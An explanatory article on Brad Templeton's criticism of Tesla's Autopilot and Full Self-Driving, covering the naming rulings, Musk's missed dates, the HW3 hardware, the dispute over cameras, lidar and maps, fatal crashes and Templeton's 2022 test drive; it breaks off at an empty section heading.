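# Brad Templeton on Tesla Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and camera-only autonomy

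## Brad Templeton, Tesla's products and Tesla's promises

Brad Templeton is a software entrepreneur and writer who has followed automated driving since 2007. For years he has argued that Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, took the wrong approach to driverless cars. Tesla relies on cameras and on software that works out the layout of the road as the car drives. Most rival teams add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and a detailed stored map of lanes and fixed objects, which the car compares with what its sensors detect. In *I get and review Tesla FSD*, Templeton (2022) called Tesla's approach a very long bet that "might even pay off", but "the wrong bet from what we know today".

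Templeton worked in software before he worked on cars. In 1979 he helped port VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, to the Commodore PET computer, according to Jalopnik's *Respected Automated Driving Expert Gives Tesla FSD Beta An "F"*. He founded ClariNet, which the Foresight Institute describes as the world's first "dot-com" company, and chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. From 2010 to 2013 he worked on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He advised the project on strategy and future technology for two years, according to OpenExO's speaker biography, *Brad Templeton*. He has also been a safety driver in the Google car, riding in it to stop or correct it. He now writes about the industry for Forbes and reprints many of those articles on his blog, where he argues with readers at length in the comments.

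Templeton discloses financial and personal ties to both sides of the dispute. He owns a 2018 Tesla Model 3 and shares in both Tesla and Google's parent company, and he has friends at Waymo and many other firms in the field. He also writes that he loves Tesla and likes Musk, and that nothing he publishes could move either share price. His disclosure does not mention Quanergy, a lidar company that the Foresight Institute lists him as advising. That tie is directly relevant because he faults Tesla for leaving out lidar, among other things.

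### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla has sold two driving systems. Autopilot, the older one, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, can also follow a route through city streets, make the turns and park. Both need a human to watch the road constantly and take over when the software errs. Tesla included Autopilot as standard from April 2019 until January 2026. It has since withdrawn Autopilot, and customers can now subscribe only to FSD, under the name FSD (Supervised).

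SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Stanford CIS's *Tesla 'full self-driving' comes under fire* explains that up to Level 2 a human drives and supervises the software, and from Level 3 the vehicle drives. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are Level 2 systems. A Level 4 car needs no human within set places and conditions, and a robotaxi has to reach that level because it carries paying passengers with no human driver. Fortune (2020) noted that Tesla was talking about both levels at once. Musk kept predicting cars that would work as robotic taxis, while the company told buyers that the software required "active driver supervision".

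The gap between supervised and unsupervised driving is wider than the numbering suggests. In a supervised car, a person catches the software's mistakes, so it can err fairly often and the car still arrives safely. In an unsupervised car, nobody is there to catch them. Templeton says the software must then work 99.9999% of the time, which means a thousand times fewer failures than at 99.9%, a rate that may already look amazing to a newcomer. Musk made much the same point in 2017, saying that people would not be comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand.

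Developers disagree about how to cross that gap. Templeton says most work only on full autonomy, within a limited but useful set of streets and situations. Tesla, the supplier Mobileye and a few others start with driver assistance and keep improving it. He thinks Tesla also picked the harder product, because its cars have to work wherever their owners take them, while a taxi company can choose its cities and skip awkward roads.

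### The names

Tesla first gave FSD to selected owners as a "beta", the software industry's word for a nearly finished product that outside users try before release. Templeton, who cites 45 years in software, says the right word was prototype. Tesla had announced "complete rewrites" of parts of the system, which in his experience never happens to a real beta. He thought it resembled a beta only in that some customers had it. When he gave the software an F in January 2022, part of his complaint was that Tesla kept describing it as close to release. He told a reader that he would otherwise have treated it as a prototype.

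His objection to the name "Full Self-Driving" is less explicit in that post. A reader credits him with the criticism that Tesla should not use it, and Templeton replies to the rest of the comment without disputing that. He is clearer about his standard for the term, writing that in full self-driving, doing a manoeuvre "often" means that the car can't do it.

The name "Full Self-Driving" can be read more charitably as Tesla's goal, with "beta" indicating how far along the work was. Stanford CIS (2021) reads it this way but still calls Tesla's use of the name very misleading. One of Templeton's readers, an FSD tester, also defended the label, saying it hardly mattered because people in the programme knew what they were getting. That is a fair point about testers, but a weaker one about someone choosing options on a new car. Tesla had meanwhile told the California Department of Motor Vehicles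 (DMV), in a letter, that FSD was a Level 2 driver assistance feature. A later law article, *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025), documents a broad consensus that "self-driving" fits only a system whose user need not pay attention, and it counts Tesla among those who use the term that way.

A German court ruled in July 2020 that the Autopilot branding was misleading, and in November 2023 the California DMV filed false-advertising accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences. Tesla offered two defences, neither of which depended on the product names being accurate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), it argued that the DMV could no longer bring the case because it had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without acting, and that the action violated the company's right to free speech.

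An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla in November. The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December and announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The DMV also cited a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It said that cars with these features could not drive autonomously when Tesla published that sentence, and still could not.

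The judge was blunter about the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" than about "Autopilot". Electrek reported that she found "Autopilot" not "unambiguously false", but part of a tradition of using ambiguity to mislead buyers while keeping some deniability. She found that "Full Self-Driving Capability" would probably lead a reasonable consumer to think the car could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* quotes her order as calling that belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

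She had proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the California DMV confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations.

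In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked a court to reverse the ruling, saying that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla also wants the right to use the old names again, ArcaMax reported. In Europe, however, Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the company began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in the autumn of 2026, while it sought approval there. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving".

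A California regulator agrees with Templeton about Tesla's product names, though Tesla's lawsuit could change that. The ruling addresses what buyers would believe and does not settle how good the software is or could become.

### The dates

Musk has also repeatedly told the public when the driver would become unnecessary. In *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions*, written after Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Templeton (2025) remarked that Musk had been calling unsupervised FSD imminent for over eight years and had never met the deadline. "Unsupervised" here means that no human, in the car or elsewhere, is watching to prevent a crash. The predictions go back further than eight years.

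Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the newest date in October 2026, when he said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Elluswamy was describing owners adding their cars to Tesla's own robotaxi fleet. An owner's car would then drive itself only where that service already runs.

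| When and where Musk said it | What he promised | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, interview with Fortune | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016, press conference | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019, interview reported by CNBC | "Feature complete" FSD, from parking lot to destination with no intervention | End of 2019 | Missed |
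| April 2019, Tesla investor event | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; the service opened in June 2025 |
| July 2023, AI conference in Shanghai | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025, earnings call | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on 22 June with a safety monitor in each car |
| June 2025, post on X | A new car that drives itself from the factory to a customer's home | 28 June 2025 | Met |
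| July 2025, earnings call | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025, earnings call | Owners able to add their cars to Tesla's fleet | 2026 | Now second quarter of 2027 (Lambert) |
| October 2025, earnings call (Templeton) | No safety drivers in "at least parts of Austin" | End of 2025 | Missed; rides without them followed in 2026 |
| January 2026, earnings call | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | By November, driverless service only in cities in Texas and Florida |

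Musk's big predictions have all come out late. If he were merely uncertain, some would have come true early. In 2015 he put the goal about two years away, and for most of the following decade he kept putting it a year or two away. Another date from him is therefore very little help in predicting when it will happen. He partly admitted this in July 2023, when he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time". In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over the dates, after Tesla argued that such statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that nobody should rely on.

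Musk usually cautions that regulators may take longer. That explains some of the gaps in coverage, but not the missed deadline for a million robotaxis. In early 2021, after that deadline had passed, Tesla told the California DMV that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving. If Lambert is right, the obstacle in California today is also partly Tesla's choice. He reports that the company keeps safety drivers there because it does not want to give the state the data required for a permit beyond Level 2.

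The more recent promises look better, mostly because they are smaller. In 2016 Musk promised a drive across the continent, and by October 2025 he was promising to remove the safety drivers in parts of one city. At the time, Templeton called this Tesla's boldest promise, because it left barely two months, and suggested that the company might meet it by greatly limiting which streets the cars used. Tesla missed the date but removed the safety drivers the following year, so ten years of missed dates had not meant that it never would.

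The main limit on this kind of evidence is that dates can slip either because a method is hopeless or because the method is sound and the boss is an optimist. The table doesn't distinguish between those cases or compare cameras with lidar. In 2022, Templeton said that Tesla was waiting for a breakthrough, and that nobody can put a probability on breakthroughs because "they happen or they don't".

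### The hardware

One promise had no deadline and concerned cars that people already owned. From October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla stated on its website that its vehicles had the hardware for full self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025). The earliest of those cars turned out to need a new computer, HW3, which Tesla introduced in 2019 and again said was enough. Relying on this claim, some owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for FSD, according to the Chinese outlet Sina Auto (新浪汽车's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026)), which puts the number of cars with HW3 at about four million.

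In January 2022 Templeton told a reader that Tesla regularly claimed all cars back to about 2016 had what they needed, but that they had already required a processor upgrade and "probably will require another one". He was right about HW3, which Musk acknowledged on an earnings call in April 2026 could not run unsupervised FSD. HW3's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch the data its neural networks need, is one eighth of that of its successor, which Tesla calls HW4 or AI4. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla HW3*, from accounts of the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, that Musk blamed a controller fault for cutting the figure to an eighth when it should have been a third.

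Tesla's remedy for HW3 owners has changed several times. In October 2025 the company was still working on a plan and was preparing a "lite" version of its newest software for them. In April 2026 Musk suggested building small factories to replace the computers and cameras in old cars. Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026) reports that Tesla gave no timetable on its July earnings call. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that in October Tesla passed over a shareholder question about the upgrade that was among the five most popular. In December, when an owner asked, Musk agreed that HW3 customers should be able to move their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount on it, but he gave no amount, date or conditions. Schock takes this to mean that Tesla has effectively abandoned the retrofit,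 while 新浪汽车 reports only that Musk gave no update on it. Customers who accept the offer will still have to watch the road, because the FSD version that Tesla began releasing on 21 November requires supervision.

This failure reveals more about the engineering than the missed dates do. Tesla told buyers that particular hardware was sufficient before it knew what the task would require, and it was wrong. But the limit Musk describes is in the computer, so it does not show that eight cameras are inadequate. An owner with HW4 could reasonably reply that the sensors have not yet been the bottleneck.

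It is uncertain whether the buyers can recover anything as a group. A federal judge in San Francisco let them sue as a class in August 2025, reasoning that people interested in FSD would have gone to Tesla's website because the company does not use mass advertising or independent dealers. An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026. It found no proof that every class member had seen the same statement about the hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

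## The engineering argument about cameras, lidar and maps

Templeton objects to Tesla's engineering mostly because of timing. He accepts that cameras will probably be enough one day, but he says nobody knows when, and that lidar and detailed maps are a faster and safer route for now. Tesla answers that a driverless car needs excellent vision anyway, and that work on anything else delays it.

### How cameras and lidar measure distance

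Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after one microsecond came from an object 150 metres away. *Cameras or Lasers?*, an article on Templeton's website, describes the Velodyne unit that many early teams used, which had 64 lasers on a cylinder that spun ten times a second. Each spin gave a three-dimensional picture of the scene. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as by day.

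A camera records only brightness and colour, so software has to infer distance, which it can do by triangulating between two cameras. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have focal length f, an object that shifts by d between the two images is at distance Z = fB/d. The shift shrinks as the object gets further away, so a small error in measuring the shift produces a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. Templeton puts the range of ordinary stereo vision at about 60 metres, but he wants reliable 3D perception to about 100 metres in town and 200 to 250 on a highway.

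Software can also compare successive frames from one moving camera, since nearby things shift more than distant ones. But an object directly in the car's path hardly shifts at all. A third method is to train a neural network on huge numbers of images until it learns cues to depth. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that Tesla probably used this method, because its front cameras were too close together to triangulate. Leaf Jiang, whose company develops triangulating cameras, warned in the same article that a learned system can confuse an adult at 50 metres with a child at 25. Miller writes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla uses both stereo and motion, and cites the company's estimate that its cars can detect vehicles about 250 metres ahead.

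Radar measures distance and speed directly and works through thick fog, but its low resolution makes it hard to distinguish a stalled car from a roadside sign. Most car radars therefore ignored fixed objects.

### Why a missed obstacle is worse than a phantom

A car's software can miss a real obstacle, which engineers call a false negative, or detect one that isn't there, a false positive. Templeton wants persistent misses to be rarer than one in many millions, because a single one can kill. A false positive makes the car brake or swerve for nothing, which can injure someone but usually ends safely. He prefers a sensor that breaks down completely to one that silently misses things, since the software can detect a breakdown and pull the car over.

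Templeton wants lidar mainly because anything as big as a pedestrian or a car within its range reflects some of the pulses, so the software registers an object even when it cannot classify it. The car can then follow a crude but safe rule and stop. Cameras are much better than lidar at identifying the object.

Templeton illustrated this division of labour with numbers in *LIDAR (lasers) and cameras together* (Robohub, 2017). In his example, a vision system makes one error in every 10,000 obstacles. A car meets thousands of obstacles an hour, so one that relied on this system for detection would miss something every few hours. If lidar detected the obstacles instead, and the camera recognised birds that the car need not brake for, the same error rate would cause one unnecessary stop every year or two.

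Templeton's target of 99.9999% reliability is less than one percentage point above 99%, but it requires 10,000 times fewer errors. A camera system that is 99% reliable fails once in 100 attempts, while one that meets the target fails once in a million.

These percentages need a unit, and Templeton admits that good measures of perception are hard to find. Missing an object in one video frame is like blinking and rarely matters, but missing it for several seconds can be fatal. Successive frames are not independent chances to spot the object, because a truck that blends into the sky in one frame will probably blend into the next. His figures therefore illustrate the size of the gap but are not a testable specification.

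### Predictable prices and unpredictable breakthroughs

Early critics of lidar pointed to its price. The Velodyne unit cost $75,000, more than most cars, and in 2013 journalists were reporting that camera systems had solved the problem. Templeton (2013), in *Affordable robocars*, compared this objection to lidar's price to looking at a $3,000 disk drive in 1982 and concluding that nobody should plan to store large files on disk. Velodyne built its lidars by hand in small numbers, and Templeton expected mass production to cut the price, as it had for other electronics.

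Templeton thought progress in computer vision was harder to predict than progress in lidar. Faster chips would help, but reliable recognition also needed new algorithms. If a vision system had already worked but taken an hour of supercomputer time per frame, engineers could have estimated when the computing would become affordable, but no such system existed. He concluded that a team should build on lidar, whose progress it could plan around, and adapt much of that work to cameras if the breakthrough in vision came.

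Templeton was right about the price of lidar. Miller reports that Velodyne's automotive lidars had fallen to around $500 at production volumes by 2020. That is more than 99% below the $75,000 roof unit's price, though the two are not quite comparable. Miller also cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030. Templeton disclosed his role at Quanergy in *Cameras or Lasers?*, where he cited the company's prices as evidence that lidar was getting cheap.

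His forecast for the cars was much less accurate. In the same article he wrote that the first consumer robocars "should arrive around 2017 to 2019", and he expected them to carry lidar, but they did not arrive. In *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (2022), Templeton wrote that perception was no longer a major obstacle for teams with lidar and maps. Those teams were held up by the enormous, detailed work of making sure that a car could handle unusual situations. This was a bigger problem than the one cheap lidar had solved, and Tesla would face it too.

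### The Brown and Huang crashes

Templeton summarised the two philosophies in *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019), and made his strongest claim in the comments below it. When a reader said lidar would not make enough difference, Templeton replied that Joshua Brown and Walter Huang would be alive if their cars had carried it. Both men died in Teslas running on Autopilot. Brown's car hit the side of a white truck crossing a Florida highway in May 2016. Huang's hit a barrier at a highway exit in Mountain View, California, in March 2018.

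The official findings on Brown partly support Templeton. According to Miller, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vision system had failed to detect the broad side of a white truck against a bright sky. A truck's side is large and reflects laser pulses whatever its colour. But the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention. Templeton wrote on Robohub that a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was surprisingly favourable to Tesla.

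The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's limitations led it to steer Huang's car into the gore, the wedge of road between a highway and its exit, while he was distracted. Templeton, who drives that ramp often, said that lidar software might not understand the gore either, but would not miss a large barrier directly ahead. His reader replied that a better map of the lanes would have been a cheaper fix. Templeton also wants such maps, so the crash supports his argument for maps at least as well as his argument for lidar.

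Neither car relied on cameras alone, since Tesla still fitted radar. But an extra sensor is only useful if the software acts on what it detects, and most car radars ignored fixed objects like Huang's barrier. Uber's prototype had lidar, yet it killed a pedestrian in Arizona five days before Huang's crash. The NTSB found that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Templeton remarked that "not even" Uber's car would have hit Huang's barrier. Lidar would very likely have detected both the truck and the barrier, but whether it would have saved the two men depends on the braking software Tesla would have written for it.

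### Tesla's case and Templeton's replies

Tesla presented its case to investors at its Autonomy Day in April 2019. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called it "a crutch" that gives developers a false sense of progress. Karpathy pointed out that the audience had driven there using their eyes, without lasers. Signs, traffic lights and lane markings are made for people to see, so a car has to understand images whatever other sensors it carries. Tesla argued that once a car does this well enough to judge every distance, lidar adds no new information.

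Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000. At that price, Tesla could put cameras on every car it sold and collect video from all of them. It had over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Karpathy later said that each extra sensor also complicates the supply chain, needs calibration and bloats the code.

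Templeton usually answers the point about human eyes by saying that birds fly by flapping their wings, but aircraft designers used a different method. Computers have nothing like a human brain, so he thinks it makes sense to compensate with senses that people lack. He adds in *I get and review Tesla FSD* that Tesla doesn't follow the human model either, since people can drive with one eye and its cars have eight cameras. He grants that human drivers prove driving by sight is possible, but we can't infer from this when computers will be able to do it.

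The two sides disagree about cost partly because they are talking about different products. One of Templeton's readers calculated that a $5,000 lidar adds about a cent per mile to the cost of a robotaxi, assuming it lasts 500,000 miles, compared with the fares of a dollar a mile that Musk was talking about. For cars sold to customers, Templeton says each part adds two to five times its cost to the list price, so even a $500 lidar would add $1,000 to $2,500. Tesla also wanted its software to run on cars it had already sold. Templeton himself once called cameras and radar the only practical choice for driver assistance, but he objects to making the same choice for cars with no driver.

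Musk's best technical argument is that sensors can disagree. In 2021, when Tesla was dropping radar, he said that vision should be believed over radar when the two conflict because it is more precise, InsideEVs reported. In 2025 he went further and said that lidar and radar make cars less safe through "sensor contention", according to Electrek.

Templeton had already admitted that combining sensors (sensor fusion) can make the data worse. If a car trusts one sensor over the other, it will sometimes trust the wrong one. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the phantom obstacles of both. If each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. If each also reports one phantom per 1,000 miles, the car will brake for about two phantoms over that distance.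 Given how Templeton weighs missed obstacles against phantoms, that is an excellent trade, although fog can undo the benefit by degrading cameras and lidar together.

He also thinks that good fusion doesn't involve choosing between sensors, because it combines their raw data before drawing conclusions from either one. Jesse Levinson of Zoox, a robotaxi company that uses several kinds of sensor, told him that contradictory data need not be a drawback if the engineers are good. A commentator quoted by iMOVE Australia was less confident, calling it "pathologically difficult" to get the balance right in all situations. His example was a curved highway where lidar detects an oncoming car that seems to be on a collision course, and only the camera or a map shows the barrier in between.

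Tesla's removal of radar is the nearest thing to a test, and the results conflict. Karpathy said that the vision-only system significantly outperformed the old one. Templeton noted that a year later Autopilot still had a lower top speed than before, and that many owners complained of more phantom braking. Those complaints are not a controlled comparison, and new software may have caused the extra braking. Still, if radar had been causing the confusion, owners should have noticed less phantom braking after its removal.

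Musk had earlier preferred radar to lidar. Geo Week News (2019) quotes him as saying that an active sensor should use a wavelength that penetrates obstructions, and that lidar works "in the visible spectrum", which cameras already cover. He was wrong about the spectrum, since the Velodyne's light was near-infrared, but radar does cope better with fog. Tesla began removing radar two years later. Miller reports that a high-resolution radar returned with the HW4 computer in late 2023. However, *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach* (Prior, 2026) describes Tesla's robotaxis as using only cameras.

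### Maps

Musk also rejected detailed maps at Autonomy Day, calling them "a really bad idea". SAE's *The Navigator* (2021) noted that almost every other developer disagreed. Musk argued that a car that needs the map will fail when the road changes, and that making the map is a waste of time if the car doesn't need it.

Templeton rejects both halves. A car that can drive without a map must be able to work out the layout of the road, so it can save that layout for the next car. He calls this memory. In the comments on *Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams* (2019), he explained that GPS gives a rough position, and the software then finds the precise position by searching the map for the place that best matches its sensor data. Where the map and the sensor data still differ, the road has probably changed. The map can also record which lane a traffic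 light controls, or that the lines ahead mark an exit gore and not a new lane. Huang died because his Tesla mistook a gore for a lane.

When part of the map is wrong, Templeton says, the car has to drive there roughly as a Tesla drives everywhere, using whatever is still correct. He thinks this will rarely happen, because only the first car to reach a changed street gets no warning. One reader worried about the computing power required, and objected that rain, glare and shadows would make the software report changes constantly. Templeton replied that the software compares the two pictures only after reducing them to a more manageable form, and that most teams do not use neural networks for this step. His reply addresses the concern about computing power better than the one about false alarms.

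Templeton supposes that mapping a mile of road costs $1,000, a figure he considers too high, and spreads that cost over the thousands of people who drive the mile every day. At 1,000 trips a day, the map costs about a quarter of a cent per trip over a year, provided all those cars share it. A robotaxi company whose own cars pass only ten times a day would pay about 27 cents per trip, and the cost per trip would be higher on country roads.

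Tesla's claim about scale is strongest on this point. Map Happenings (2022) argued that dedicated mapping fleets have too few vehicles to collect the data and keep it current, while a car that needs no detailed map can, in theory, go anywhere. Templeton answers that Google's Street View team had already driven the country's roads, and that Mobileye builds maps from reports sent by its customers' cars. Tesla's fleet could do the same. Tesla already uses maps that include the number of lanes but not the exact geometry, and by Templeton's account it updates them from its fleet. The disagreement is therefore about how much detail the maps should store. Tesla has yet to demonstrate the promised advantage in scale, since its driverless service still covers only parts of a few cities.

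### The dispute in 2026

Waymo now makes a stronger claim than Templeton's. In August 2026 its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that cameras could roughly match human drivers, but that with weak sensors the "safety curve" flattens "way too early", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). He said that each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times more work, and described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar picked out a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely detect. On cost, Dolgov makes the same argument as Templeton's disk-drive comparison. Prior reports him saying that Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware, each much cheaper than the last, so today's lidar price has "a fairly short shelf life".

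Later that month, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) stated that cameras "aren't enough" and described its maps as a "mental memory" that the car uses as one more input. It also warned against software that turns pixels directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily tell why it fails. Waymo adds a separate system to check every planned path. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo called developing driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit".

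Waymo has an obvious interest in making this argument. Its 200 million miles are good evidence that cameras, lidar, radar and maps together are sufficient, but they cannot show that lidar is necessary, because Waymo has not run a comparable fleet without it. The equipment also doesn't solve every problem. California has since ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars drove into an active construction zone.

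Camera-based software has meanwhile improved a great deal. In 2019 Weinberger and colleagues found that camera estimates became much more accurate when converted into the kind of 3D point cloud that lidar produces, and Tesla adopted the technique. For FSD version 15, Tesla claims 25 times fewer critical interventions, a term it has not defined. It credits a vision network trained on millions of internet videos, according to a summary of *Tesla FSD V15 Offers Stunning Visualizations That Distract From "25x"* on Templeton's site. A 25-fold improvement would take a system from 99% to 99.96%, which is about a third of the way to 99.9999%, counting in nines. Tesla has not published its starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how far it still has to go.

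NHTSA is examining the weakness that Dolgov described. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of FSD in about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Miller explains that the agency is examining whether FSD can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, as well as whether drivers were paying attention. By March 2026 NHTSA had three open investigations of FSD, according to *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026), a blog post credited to TheStreet. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

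A camera-only car could pass NHTSA's test without being able to drive through fog, if it recognised the problem and slowed down or stopped in time. Miller describes a Waymo in dense San Francisco fog that found a safe place to pull over and suspended the trip. Radar works through fog, but lidar would only partly help Tesla in such weather because fog blocks laser pulses too.

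## Supervised driving: test drives, driver attention and safety figures

Templeton got FSD on his car in January 2022 and gave it an F. According to Jalopnik, he ran version 10.8 in his Model 3 on a 3.5-mile loop around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, in good light and weather. The streets were near Tesla's Silicon Valley base and not especially difficult to drive.

### The 2022 test

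Templeton graded each error. Two, he wrote, would have immediately ended a human's driving test. In one, the car suddenly left its route for a left-turn lane and tried to turn on a red light. In the other, it drove straight out or veered towards oncoming traffic from a left-turn-only lane. He also gave an F for steering towards a trailer at the side of a quiet street, for freezing at a right turn that had its own protected lane, and for sitting in a bike lane while it checked the traffic. Lesser faults, such as jerky acceleration, got a D.

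Templeton judged FSD as an attempt at a car that needs no driver. In *I get and review Tesla FSD* he agreed that it was amazing that software could drive at all without detailed maps, and said other carmakers had nothing like it. But he had ridden in many self-driving teams' prototypes, and he always called them "boring", which he meant as praise.

Templeton compared FSD with human drivers, who by his figures have a ding every 100,000 miles, an insurance claim every 250,000 and a crash involving the police every 500,000. He estimated that FSD, on roads that were at all challenging, averaged no more than a few dozen miles before doing something that would cause a ding, which is a few thousand times as often as a human driver. He wrote that members of the public are impressed when they see one mistake in 100 miles, while engineers would call one serious mistake in 10,000 miles a failure.

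He also compared FSD with Uber's test cars, which needed about one intervention every 13 miles at the time of the fatal Arizona crash. He gave Uber's car an F too and thought FSD was worse at what it was trying to do. The comparison is loose because test companies tell their drivers to take over at the first doubt, while an owner who wants to see what the car will do next may wait longer.

Templeton's 3.5-mile loop shows that FSD was far from ready for those streets, though one driver on one short route can't give a reliable national error rate. He hoped that more miles might improve the record, but argued that a good system almost never drives any road this badly, "let alone the first road you drive leaving your house". If FSD had made one serious error per 1,000 miles, the chance of two or more on a single lap would have been about one in 160,000. That supports his argument, but the calculation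 assumes that errors occur at random, and in practice they cluster at junctions the software handles badly.

Version 10.9 arrived almost at once and fixed some of the faults Templeton had filmed. The car now handled the protected right-turn lane, and it got through the forced left-turn lane correctly on three tries. At the spot where it had tried to run the red light, it swerved into the turn lane on two of three laps and then corrected itself. Templeton suspected that Tesla had seen his video, because minor updates don't usually fix such specific problems. If so, he said, the fixes meant only that Tesla repairs the bugs people report. Three tries are also too few to show that an occasional fault is fixed.

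### Later versions

Supervised FSD has improved greatly since then. Electrek's *I tested Tesla's latest 'mind blowing' Full Self-Driving v14* describes a 125-mile test of version 14 and calls it the most impressive Level 2 system in a consumer car, though still far from unsupervised driving. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Blew Me Away. I Still Wouldn't Buy It*, Hogan (2025) let the car drive about 145 of 150 miles and took over only to park or, occasionally, for fun.

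Templeton's criticism also changed. In 2022 he was listing blunders from a single lap. By January 2026 he was writing for Forbes to criticize the conclusions people draw from seeing 200 perfect drives in a row. The forum thread *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* reproduces part of the article, in which he suggests that "maybe Tesla only needs to get 20 times better" to meet Musk's goal of driving twice as well as humans. His earlier estimate put the gap in the thousands, though it used a different measure. His standard was still a car that nobody supervises.

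### Complacency and the steering wheel

People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, a tendency called automation complacency. FSD in 2022 was too erratic to encourage this. Templeton found it more stressful than Autopilot, because he was responsible for a car whose next move he couldn't predict. A version that errs once in several months gives its owner much less reason to keep watching. In *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* (2016), written after Joshua Brown's death, Templeton noted that most people who trust such a system too much get away with it, which reinforces the habit. Walter Huang had complained about Autopilot's behaviour at the exit where he later died, but Templeton remarked that Huang still "fell into not looking".

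Autopilot originally checked driver attention only by sensing the slight turning force, or torque, that a hand on the steering wheel usually applies. If the car detects none, it displays a warning, then sounds one, and eventually slows to a stop. In *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot* (2020), Templeton explained that a driver can hold the wheel properly and still get the warning, and that a weight on the rim can fool the sensor. He added that crash reports often overstate the evidence when they say a driver's hands were off the wheel, because the car records only that it detected no torque.

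The NTSB criticised this check after both deaths. In Brown's case, it found that torque was a poor measure of attention, since driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In Huang's case, it concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had made it easier for him to become complacent. Templeton was slightly more cautious about the game, because it was logged several minutes before the crash. The NTSB blamed both the drivers and the product, which is close to Templeton's position.

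### Better safeguards

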